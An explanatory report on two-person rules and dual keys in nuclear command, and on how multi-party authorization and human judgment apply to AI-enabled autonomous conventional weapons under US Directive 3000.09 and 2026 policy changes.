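# Dual-Key and Multi-Party Authorization for Conventional AI-Enabled Weapons

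## What are two-person rules and dual keys, and how do they work for nuclear weapons?

A two-person rule requires two authorized people for an act, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. A dual key requires two separate parties, such as two governments, to consent before anyone can use a weapon. The United States applied both to nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and its missile crews still follow the two-person rule. Armed forces now also field conventional (non-nuclear) weapons that can find and attack targets with little human involvement at the moment of attack, and some of these use artificial intelligence to recognize targets. Proposals to require a second key for such weapons borrow from nuclear practice.

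### The always/never problem

Governments require a nuclear weapon to always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, states that a weapon must detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason". In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan calls this the "always/never dilemma", a phrase he credits to his colleague Peter Feaver, and writes that the American nuclear commands "have been asked to do the impossible".

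The demands conflict because most measures that serve one weaken the other. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) writes that a leader who lets lower commanders fire without asking again shortens the response to an attack, but removes layers of authorization and so makes unwanted use more likely. Arceneaux also writes that adding oversight protects better against unwanted use, but slows the response and gives an enemy a better chance of destroying the arsenal or leaving it leaderless before it can fire. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), Feaver and Geers add a third demand, civilian control far stricter than anything conventional weapons require, and call the result a trilemma.

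"Never" covers two dangers that need different remedies. Arceneaux distinguishes accidental use, caused by mishandling or poor design, from unauthorized use, in which the people who hold the weapon fire it without permission. Engineers deal with accidents, and the Pentagon's handbook sets limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation. In normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In a credible accident, such as a plane crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million. No such figure exists for the chance that an officer acts without authorization or misreads an order. Two-person rules and keys address these human risks.

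### How the two-person rule works

The two-person rule is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act" on a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, in the words of a 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction on tamper control. The Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), which cover the Minuteman III missile, require at least two authorized people during any operation with a nuclear weapon unless a specific rule makes an exception. Both must know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorized step.

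The Pentagon also screens both people through a reliability program that includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of personnel files and an interview. Supervisors then re-evaluate them periodically. The safety rules apply "even during war". Commanders may deviate from them in an emergency, but even then, nobody may expend a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

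In rough outline, two certified officers are on duty in a launch control center. One may sleep, but both must be awake whenever the sealed container of authenticators (the secret material for checking that an order is genuine) is unlocked. When a coded order arrives, both officers must authenticate it before either begins the commands that enable and launch the missiles.

Older missiles had launch controls laid out so that one person could not operate them alone. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser as saying that the Titan II would not launch unless two keys were turned at the same time, and that the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. An officer who overpowered his partner and took the second key would still have been unable to turn both keys at once.

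The Minuteman rules also require a check from other launch centers. At least two centers in a squadron must normally monitor each missile and be able to cancel, or "inhibit," a launch command. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized command must start to inhibit it at once. If only one center has sent a launch command, a timer delays it for at least 30 minutes so that the others have time to notice and cancel it. This delay guards against an unauthorized launch while still allowing a single surviving center to launch.

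All of these checks apply to the people who carry out an order. They do not test the judgment of the person who gives it, who in the United States is the president alone. In Russia, according to Arceneaux, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff must act jointly to authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

Some nuclear weapons also have a permissive action link (PAL), which U.S. Air Force doctrine describes as a device that prevents arming or firing until someone enters an authorized code. Possessing the weapon is therefore not enough to be able to use it.

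### The dual key on Thor

Two officers in one launch center answer to the same national chain of command, whereas a dual key is meant to keep one ally from acting without the other. The standard example is Thor, an American ballistic missile that could carry a nuclear warhead up to 2,300 miles. According to Kirtland Air Force Base, the United States deployed 60 of them to Britain from August 1958, for 20 squadrons of the Royal Air Force (RAF) to operate. American personnel maintained the warheads. The Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom nuclear weapon command control and communications* dates the dual-key control of Thor from 1958 to 1963.

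Each government could thus veto a nuclear strike with Thor. This protected Washington against a British launch it had not agreed to, and London against an American launch from British soil without its consent. By design, the arrangement did not guarantee that the missiles would fly if only one government wanted to launch them.

The Minuteman rulebook's general section, which applies to all American nuclear weapons, retains part of the same idea. It requires the United States to keep custody of its weapons until a valid order permits their transfer to another country's delivery forces. Like the ban on firing without an authenticated order, this rule applies even in an emergency.

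### Preventing wrong use and ensuring right use

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines "use control" as measures that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay unauthorized use". These two functions require different measures. Second keys, codes and monitoring crews are meant to prevent unauthorized use. To ensure that an authorized launch goes ahead, a military needs backup launch centers, extra radios and more people who can act if others are killed.

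Minuteman has such a spare route in its airborne launch system, which lets an aircraft send the enable and launch commands. Ground crews must keep the aircraft locked out until ordered otherwise, and must not let a hold-off timer reach zero before then. The missile therefore has one mechanism that requires people to agree on a launch and another that allows a launch if those people are lost. Pre-delegation, which gives subordinate commanders permission in advance, also guards against that loss.

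A second key for a conventional weapon is meant to prevent improper use. It cannot make the weapon more likely to fire when it should, and may make it less likely.

### The arithmetic of two approvals

A simple probability model shows how much worse. Suppose two people must both approve each use of a weapon. The first mistakenly approves a wrongful request with probability *p*, and the second with probability *q*. They mistakenly refuse a proper request with probabilities *a* and *b*, respectively. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so an error by one does not change the probability of an error by the other.

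A wrongful release now requires both to fail, which happens with probability *pq*. A proper request gets through only if neither refuses, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so the probability of a wrongful refusal is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − *ab*.

The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon. They use *p* = *q* = 0.01 and *a* = *b* = 0.05 and include the opposite arrangement, in which either person's approval is enough.

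| Arrangement | Wrongful release | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Both must approve | 0.0001 | 0.0975 |
| Either may approve | 0.0199 | 0.0025 |

Requiring two keys cuts wrongful releases from 100 to 1 in every 10,000 wrongful requests, but raises wrongful refusals from 500 to 975 in every 10,000 proper requests. Letting either approver authorize a release has the opposite effect, and a military builds roughly this arrangement when it duplicates its launch centers. If the quality of the two approvers is fixed, choosing between these rules means trading one kind of error for the other, which is a simple form of the always/never problem.

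Whether a second approver is worth adding depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often requests are wrongful. Adding one cuts the chance of a wrongful release by 0.0099 and raises the chance of a wrongful refusal by 0.0475. If half of all requests were wrongful, the second approver would be worthwhile once a wrongful release did about 4.8 times the harm of a wrongful refusal. If only one request in a hundred were wrongful, the ratio would have to be about 475. In peacetime, the harm from wrongly releasing a nuclear weapon would easily exceed 475 times the harm from wrongly refusing to release one.

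A second key looks more useful than it is if we assume that the two approvers err independently and that delay does not matter. If both approvers trust the same faulty screen, the probability of wrongful release is much closer to *p* than to *pq*. According to the Pentagon's handbook, warhead designers typically guard against such shared failures by fitting two electrical gates that open to different signal patterns, so that a flaw in one leaves the other intact. Delay matters when the chance to fire is brief. If it lasts ten seconds, an approval that arrives in the eleventh has the same effect as a refusal and must be counted in *b*.

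### Weapons that select their own targets

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the basis of U.S. policy on autonomy in conventional weapons. It sorts weapons by what the operator does after switching them on.

Once activated, an **autonomous weapon system** can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Engaging a target means using the weapon against it, from the decision to fire to its effect on the target.

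An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can step in and stop engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. It does not need approval for each shot and proceeds unless the operator stops it.

A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The machine may still find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the munition. A homing missile that locks on after launch can qualify if its crew uses it in a way that makes the chosen target the only one likely to be in its view. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a weapon told to attack any tank of a certain model wherever it finds one would fall outside the category.

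The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on intended use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a critique from July 2026, notes that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous weapons only because of doctrine and policy. A change of orders could remove human target selection from these weapons without any change to the hardware, so a policy requiring it gives much weaker assurance than the Titan II's widely spaced keys did.

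The definitions may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the president told the defense secretary in a memorandum of June 5, 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that a rapid update could put American servicemembers, allies and partners at risk.

### Where a second consent could go

A nuclear launch has one dramatic moment when two people act together, but with an autonomous weapon, a second consent could be required at any of several less dramatic moments.

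| Point | What the second party would consent to |
|---|---|
| Development | Building a weapon of this type at all |
| Fielding | Putting the finished type into operational use |
| Deployment | Sending it to a given place or mission, with limits on area, time and targets |
| Activation | Switching on the function that selects and engages targets |
| Engagement | Firing at a particular target or group |
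| Abort | Stopping an attack, or letting it continue |

Directive 3000.09 already requires several signatures for certain autonomous weapons at the first two points. Consent given there covers every later use of the type, so it adds little work per shot but can't take account of the circumstances of any one attack. Consent at engagement can take account of them but adds work to every attack. Consent at activation falls between the two. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes how people control the automatic defenses that protect ships, vehicles and bases from incoming missiles. They set the system's rules of engagement, decide when to turn it on, and watch it so that they can turn it off, but they don't approve each target.

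Under a two-person rule, both people must agree to start an attack, but either should be able to abort it alone, because requiring both to agree would make a wrongful attack harder to stop. In the Minuteman system, another launch center can similarly inhibit a command. Aborting an attack after launch is possible only if the weapon can still receive orders. Horowitz and Scharre note that only modern, advanced munitions allow a commander to retarget or abort in flight.

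### How conventional weapons differ

The Thor force had only 60 missiles, while today's planners are thinking about unmanned weapons in large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a planned four-star headquarters for the American military's scattered drone efforts. The headquarters is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, and its mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Giving each of 1,000 drones its own pair of approvers would require 2,000 people on duty at once. Sharing approvers among drones would require fewer people, but approval requests would queue. However, Horowitz and Scharre warn that a failure in an autonomous weapon could lead it to attack many wrong targets, which is a reason to want more checks somewhere in the chain.

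Requiring a second consent at the point of engagement is hardest when there is little time to decide. A lone launch command for a Minuteman missile is held for half an hour. By contrast, Horowitz and Scharre write that a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire, and soldiers entering a room may have fractions of a second. They count at least 30 countries with human-supervised automatic defenses, which exist because some attacks arrive too fast for people to respond to each one.

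Nuclear weapons are under guard nearly all the time. Minuteman crews inspect the seals on critical launch equipment at every shift change, and the Pentagon screens everyone who has unescorted access to a weapon. Conventional munitions travel in bulk with ordinary units to places that an enemy may overrun. The controls that make nuclear custodians trustworthy and keep any one person from being alone with the weapon would be very expensive to reproduce for a drone that a small team carries into a field.

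The two officers of a missile crew sit in the same center and can speak to each other, but the second approver for a drone may be many miles from the first, or from the drone, so consent has to travel by radio. The directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing (false signals) among the causes of weapon failure. If the weapon stays locked without a second consent, an enemy can disable it by jamming the link. Letting it fire anyway when the link drops would remove the second key's protection when confusion is greatest. Nuclear planners faced a similar problem if contact with the president was lost, but they had few enough weapons that they could spend heavily on communications.

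**The harm done by not firing.** On an ordinary day, keeping a nuclear weapon locked does its owner no harm. Feaver and Geers point out that since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American military has always prepared for nuclear war but never fought one. Conventional weapons are for regular use, and some exist to stop a missile already heading for a crewed ship. The directive therefore calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging. In the illustrative arithmetic above, with one wrongful request in a hundred, a second key was justified only if a wrongful release was at least about 475 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. The ratio is nowhere near that high for a ship's last defense against an incoming missile, where a wrongful release may destroy a friendly aircraft and a wrongful refusal may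 lose the ship.

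## Who must approve an autonomous weapon before the US military builds or fields it?

Three senior Pentagon officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Any one of them can stop a weapon by refusing. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires this review in addition to the approvals that any other weapon needs. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking officer in the armed forces, take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing and upkeep, before fielding.

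### What the officials check

In a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the U.S. Department of Defense decides that the technology is mature enough to engineer into a product. Laboratory research and field experiments come earlier and need no senior approval. The department defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, regardless of how the military bought it. A prototype therefore counts as fielded if a unit takes it on real missions, but not if the unit only tries it out in an exercise.

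The officials work through seven items at each gate, which the table groups by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Controls, training and doctrine have demonstrably made this possible |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon keeps to the time, area and other limits its commanders intend, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
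| Harm to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for this risk | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design makes failures unlikely and limits their consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
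| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and the controls are clear, including how to switch functions on and off |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review mostly checks designs and plans, and the second mostly checks evidence. Neither sets a minimum amount of human involvement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 U.S. government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, which can mean different things for different weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The primer also explains that human judgment covers how, when, where and why a force uses a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. The three officials can therefore approve a weapon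 that picks its own targets if they think people have exercised enough judgment beforehand.

### The four exemptions

Many weapons with autonomous functions never reach these officials. The directive exempts four groups from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers;
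- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as some forms of jamming.

The last three exemptions cover only weapons aimed at "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

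An exempt weapon still needs ordinary approval, testing and a legal review. The developer must also record why the weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. A military service that is unsure whether a weapon needs the senior review can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel of officials from the main Pentagon offices. But the directive does not require the service to ask, and it names no outside official who must confirm the exemption. In practice, the organization that wants the weapon makes the first decision on whether the three senior officials must review it.

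Whether a weapon is exempt depends on how the military intends to use it. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or field of warfare, therefore need the senior officials' approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

### Two weapons on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart that reduces these rules to yes-or-no questions. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon does not need a new senior review. The table applies these questions to two hypothetical weapons. The first is a gun on a crewed warship that shoots down incoming missiles. The second is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one attacks any tank within a set area.

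| Question | Anti-missile gun | Tank-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | No | No |
| Is it an operator-supervised defense of people's platforms or installations against very fast or massed attacks on them, aimed at materiel? | Yes | No |
| Is it an operator-supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles or vessels, aimed at materiel? | No | No |
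| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? | No | No |
| **Result** | Ordinary approval | Senior review at both gates |

Once the crew switches on its automatic mode, the gun selects which missiles to fire at and when, so it is an autonomous weapon. It is exempt from the senior review because an operator watches it and can stop it, the missiles are materiel, and the attack leaves little time to respond. On an uncrewed vessel, the same gun would qualify for exemption under the third question instead. If the navy reprogrammed it to fire at people, it would lose the exemption.

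Suppose the operator draws a box ten kilometers on each side, sets a two-hour limit and launches the munition. The operator has chosen an area and a type of target, but not a particular tank. A type of target is not a specific target group, so the munition is not semi-autonomous, however small the box. The box and time limit do help the munition at the review, where officials check for such limits.

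If the operator instead picks out a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft has found, the same munition counts as semi-autonomous. A developer who intends both uses needs the senior review, because the directive covers weapons with both modes. But the limits of semi-autonomous use are also unclear. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may search for them one by one. If they may, a weapon exempt from the senior review would do much the same thing as the one that needs six signatures.

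Such weapons have existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy can loiter for up to nine hours, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). It attacks any radar whose emissions match an entry in the library it carries. An American version would probably need the senior review, because a library of radar types is a list of target types.

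### Changed weapons and urgent need

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the weapon falls outside the original approval. The directive gives no measure of "substantially".

This matters most for weapons that use machine learning, because their developers retrain the software on new data as conditions change. In 2022, CSIS warned that an already formidable process could become impossible to complete if every retraining restarted it. It suggested that the senior officials approve a method for producing training data and testing updates, and list the new features that would trigger another review. The current text, from 2023, partly addresses this concern. Smaller updates need testing but no new approval, and before fielding, the officials must see proof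 that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. Retraining the tank hunter on better pictures of the same tanks would probably not require a new approval, but adding supply trucks to its targets probably would.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if any of the four signatories asks. The directive neither defines urgent need nor sets an expiry date for a waiver. The waiver covers only the review, so the weapon must still meet the general rules on human judgment and testing.

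The legal check is less secure than it was under the 2012 version of the directive, which expressly barred the deputy secretary of defense from waiving the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Under a waiver, a service would still have to conduct a legal review, but three senior officials would no longer have to verify that it had done so.

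### Three keys for a type of weapon

The senior review resembles a three-key rule, but it authorizes a type of weapon rather than each shot. If the military builds 1,000 of the tank-hunting munitions, four people give six signatures in total, whether it eventually launches one munition or all of them. None of the four has to know where a munition is going or what is in the box that day. Commanders and operators make those judgments under the law of war and their rules of engagement.

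Six signatures are a small burden, but the reviewers have to be right about situations that nobody has yet seen, and an error in an approved design goes into every copy. Three signatures protect against such an error less than three independent judgments would, because all three officials rely on the same test results and the same working group supports them. They also serve in the same department under one secretary of defense, whereas two governments held the keys to the Thor missiles.

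Officials have repeatedly mistaken this rule for one that governs each shot. CSIS quotes an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements as saying in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human to authorize the engagement at some point. CSIS says he "is simply wrong" because neither the directive nor any other Pentagon policy contained such a requirement. The directive exempts many of the defenses he was working on even from the senior review.

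The mistake has persisted since the 2012 text was replaced. A Defense Department official said in NOTUS's June 2026 news report *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the published directive explains how to get approval for weapons that need no operator in the loop.

### Has any weapon gone through the review?

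In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or any that did had received a waiver. CSIS wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organization had tried to get a weapon through the review, and took this as proof of how demanding the process was.

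A simpler explanation is that few weapons may have been far enough along in development to face the review. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control and by early 2023 was the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the directive did not cover the science and technology phase. Breaking Defense pointed out that the most advanced autonomous programs, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental at the time. The fact that no weapon had reached the review therefore does not show that approval is hard to get.

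Since then the Pentagon has stopped saying whether any weapon has gone through the review. When campaigners asked about past use of the review in January 2023, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson gave much the same answer that September. This could mean that weapons have begun to go through the review, or only that the Pentagon has become more careful about what it discloses.

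In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing, or had developed, lethal autonomous weapons. In July, Just Security found no reports that the United States had fielded offensive autonomous weapons, but also no direct Pentagon statement that it had not. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* states that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) inside an autonomous weapon.

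Congress should know more than the public does, because it has written three reporting duties into law:

- The secretary of defense must tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.
- The secretary must report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- The secretary must notify the committees of any waiver within 30 days. A summary in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists what the notice must contain: the rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice may have a classified annex.

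None of these duties gives Congress the power to approve or reject a weapon. Lawmakers learn of a waiver after the deputy secretary has granted it, and the military can field the weapon before Congress is notified.

### Loopholes and a clear path

The 2023 revision of the directive added a flow chart, a working group and more detail, but arms control advocates disliked the result. "It's not a policy of self-restraint," Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense. In her view, the directive makes it easier for the United States to develop autonomous weapons within existing law and ethical principles, and does nothing to stop them from spreading.

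Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, identified a more specific gap in the exemption added in 2023 for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. He argued that almost any weapon on a drone deep in enemy territory could count as defensive, because the drone may come under attack at any time. In his example, the military could give a robot dog carrying supplies an autonomous cannon for self-defense without senior approval, and if the robot wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them. The exemption's limit to materiel targets offers little protection in this case, because tanks usually have people inside.

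The exemption is narrower than this suggests because it requires operator supervision, so an unsupervised robot dog would not qualify. But Kallenborn is right about the wording. The exemption for crewed platforms covers only local defense against very fast or massed attacks, while the one for uncrewed vehicles has no such condition.

The 2023 text also widened the exemption for crewed platforms and installations to include networked defenses, in which the weapon and the place it protects are far apart. Breaking Defense read this to mean that a weapon could keep firing after its network failed, with no supervisor on site. The directive neither states this outright nor plainly requires such a weapon to hold fire when the link drops. It does require weapons to stop or ask for input when they can't keep an engagement within their commanders' intentions, and it defines operator supervision by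 the ability to intervene. The 2012 text barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications. The current exemption for semi-autonomous weapons omits that rule, although a weapon designed to choose its own targets in those conditions would no longer fit the definition of semi-autonomous.

Others welcomed the revision for much the same reason Wareham criticized it. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it was meant to give "a green light to commanders and project managers", who would now know what criteria they had to satisfy. Paul Scharre, Horowitz's co-author in 2015, said the old directive had required a review without explaining how to start one or whom to talk to. Horowitz called the changes relatively minor and said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

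Wareham, Klare and Scharre largely agree about what the directive does but disagree about whether it is enough. A clear procedure is useful even to people who want strong controls, because developers who can't work out how to get approval have a reason to describe their weapon as exempt. The exemptions are a better target for criticism, because even a demanding review can't protect anyone from a weapon that doesn't go through it.

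### The order to rewrite the directive

The 2023 directive may be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed 90 days for an update, and that period ended on September 3. The Pentagon appears not to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 directive remains the latest public version. Yearly reviews are due to follow the update, and CSIS observes that they would give the directive its first fixed revision cycle.

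The memorandum leaves the content of the update fairly open and does not require the Pentagon to keep or abolish the three signatures. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Its rule against suppliers disabling military AI concerns a different kind of control.

A week later, Senator Gallego wrote to the secretary with concerns about any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing friendly troops or local civilians, in the hope that the host country would then expel American forces or restrict their flights. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

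The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting the existing review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft of the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027, which the committee finished on June 10. The draft would also spell out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" involve. Human operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its target selection. The Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

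Codifying the review would make it harder to remove, because changing a statute takes an act of Congress. The Pentagon can replace the 2023 directive, which a deputy secretary signed, without a vote. A committee draft has no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. Besides codifying the review, the draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technologies.

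The same draft relies on the office of the director of operational test and evaluation, who sets standards for realistic testing and judges whether the weapons the office oversees have met them. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The three officials who sign before fielding don't test weapons themselves, so with fewer testers they would know less about a weapon when deciding whether to approve it.

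### Pressure to buy faster

The number of weapons that might need the review is likely to grow. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from roughly $226 million, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts.

On June 29, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put one official in charge of developing, buying and fielding most unmanned systems outside the largest existing programs. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) lets the new manager decide when programs move to their next stage, revise their safety certification standards and halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. It does not mention Directive 3000.09 or cancel the senior review, so a tank-hunting munition in this portfolio would still need the review's signatures.

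The memo creates an executive board to guide the manager, chaired by the deputy secretary and including the vice chairman and the under secretaries for acquisition and for research. The last three are among the four officials who sign in the senior review, so they help direct programs they may have to stop. The deputy secretary can waive that review. Serving on the board might help these officials spot problems early, but it also gives them a stake in the program's success, under a memo in which "Speed of execution is paramount". The under secretary for policy, the fourth signatory, is not among the board's named members and remains the lead on policy, but must coordinate all policy on unmanned systems with the manager.

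Hegseth has gone further with weapons that shoot down or jam drones. In a September 28 memo, he told reviewers to treat delays in counter-drone requests as operational risks and called for cutting the time for security approval of tested software from months to days or weeks, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026). In a corrected version dated November 5, he told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

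Many of these weapons are exempt from the senior review, either because they defend staffed bases under an operator's supervision or because they only jam. For exempt weapons, the main remaining checks are the ordinary approvals, which the memos speed up. Refusing a request now creates a record, but Vincent describes no similar record for approving one too quickly. This should make reviewers less likely to block a sound weapon and more likely to pass a faulty one. That may be reasonable for a base with hostile drones overhead, but it would be riskier in a review of the tank hunter.

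The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could shift authority again. Hegseth announced it on September 30 and wants it to have "service-like authorities", which could include acquisition powers like those of the Army or Navy. Vincent reported that the Pentagon is scheduled to discuss these powers with Congress by the end of December and send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. A new unified command needs authorization in law, and the Senate committee's draft would require a command for robotics and autonomous systems. The command's planners have written that if Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Under the 2023 text, a command that bought its own autonomous weapons would still have to submit any non-exempt type to the three officials, or persuade one of the signatories to ask for a waiver.

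## Who approves an individual attack, and at what point?

A named commander or operator approves an individual attack under engagement authority, which is the power to order or permit an engagement. US policy does not specify when that person must give approval. An operator may approve a single shot a second before firing, or may set a drone's search area and target type and launch it an hour before it finds a target. Some attacks, such as air strikes close to friendly troops, also require a second person's approval.

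### From detection to impact

An engagement consists of several steps that lead up to an attack, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2021). Over the years, the US military has given machines more of these steps, including finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot and homing in on the target. A military can require a person's approval before any step. The table shows the main options for a drone that attacks tanks.

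| Consent point | What the person decides | What the machine still does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target class | The drone may attack tanks of a given type, in this area, until this time | Finds a tank, chooses which one to hit, attacks |
| Naming the target or group | The drone may attack this tank, or this formation | Finds it again, times the attack, homes in |
| Releasing the weapon | The attack starts now | Homes in |
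| Confirming after launch | The object now on camera is still the right target | Makes the final dive |
| Aborting | The attack stops | Turns away or destroys itself |

A crew usually chooses a target before it fires a missile, but an operator may launch a loitering munition first and choose a target once the camera has found one. Approving the attack later lets the operator use newer information, but it leaves less time to think and often requires a working radio link.

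The last human decision comes at different points in weapons already in use. Operators mostly piloted early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, by hand until the final dive, according to Just Security. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. The drones carried software that could then rank targets and adjust course without a radio signal. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls an autonomous loitering munition, can reportedly select and attack targets with no operator involved, so the last human decision may come at launch.

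### "In" the loop and "on" the loop

Writers often classify autonomous weapons by a person's place in a "loop" of decisions. A human in the loop must act before the weapon attacks. A human on the loop watches and can stop an attack, which otherwise goes ahead. If the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

In practice, "in the loop" and "on the loop" differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose a ship's defenses propose 100 shots in a short time and the operator can consider only 80 of them. If the operator is in the loop, the system doesn't fire the other 20, even if all 20 targets are real missiles. If the operator is on the loop, it fires all 20, even if some of the targets are friendly aircraft. Jamming the operator's link has the same effect as overloading the operator, unless engineers have programmed the weapon to hold fire when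 the link drops.

Definitions of an "in-the-loop" weapon differ on who chooses the target. *Taming Killer Robots* (Cook 2019), a paper by a US Air Force lawyer, defines it as a weapon that tracks and attacks a target a human has selected. A looser 2012 definition from Human Rights Watch, quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026), allows the robot to select the target itself, provided that it uses force only on a human command. A drone that picks a tank and waits for someone to press "yes" is therefore in the loop only under the Human Rights Watch definition.

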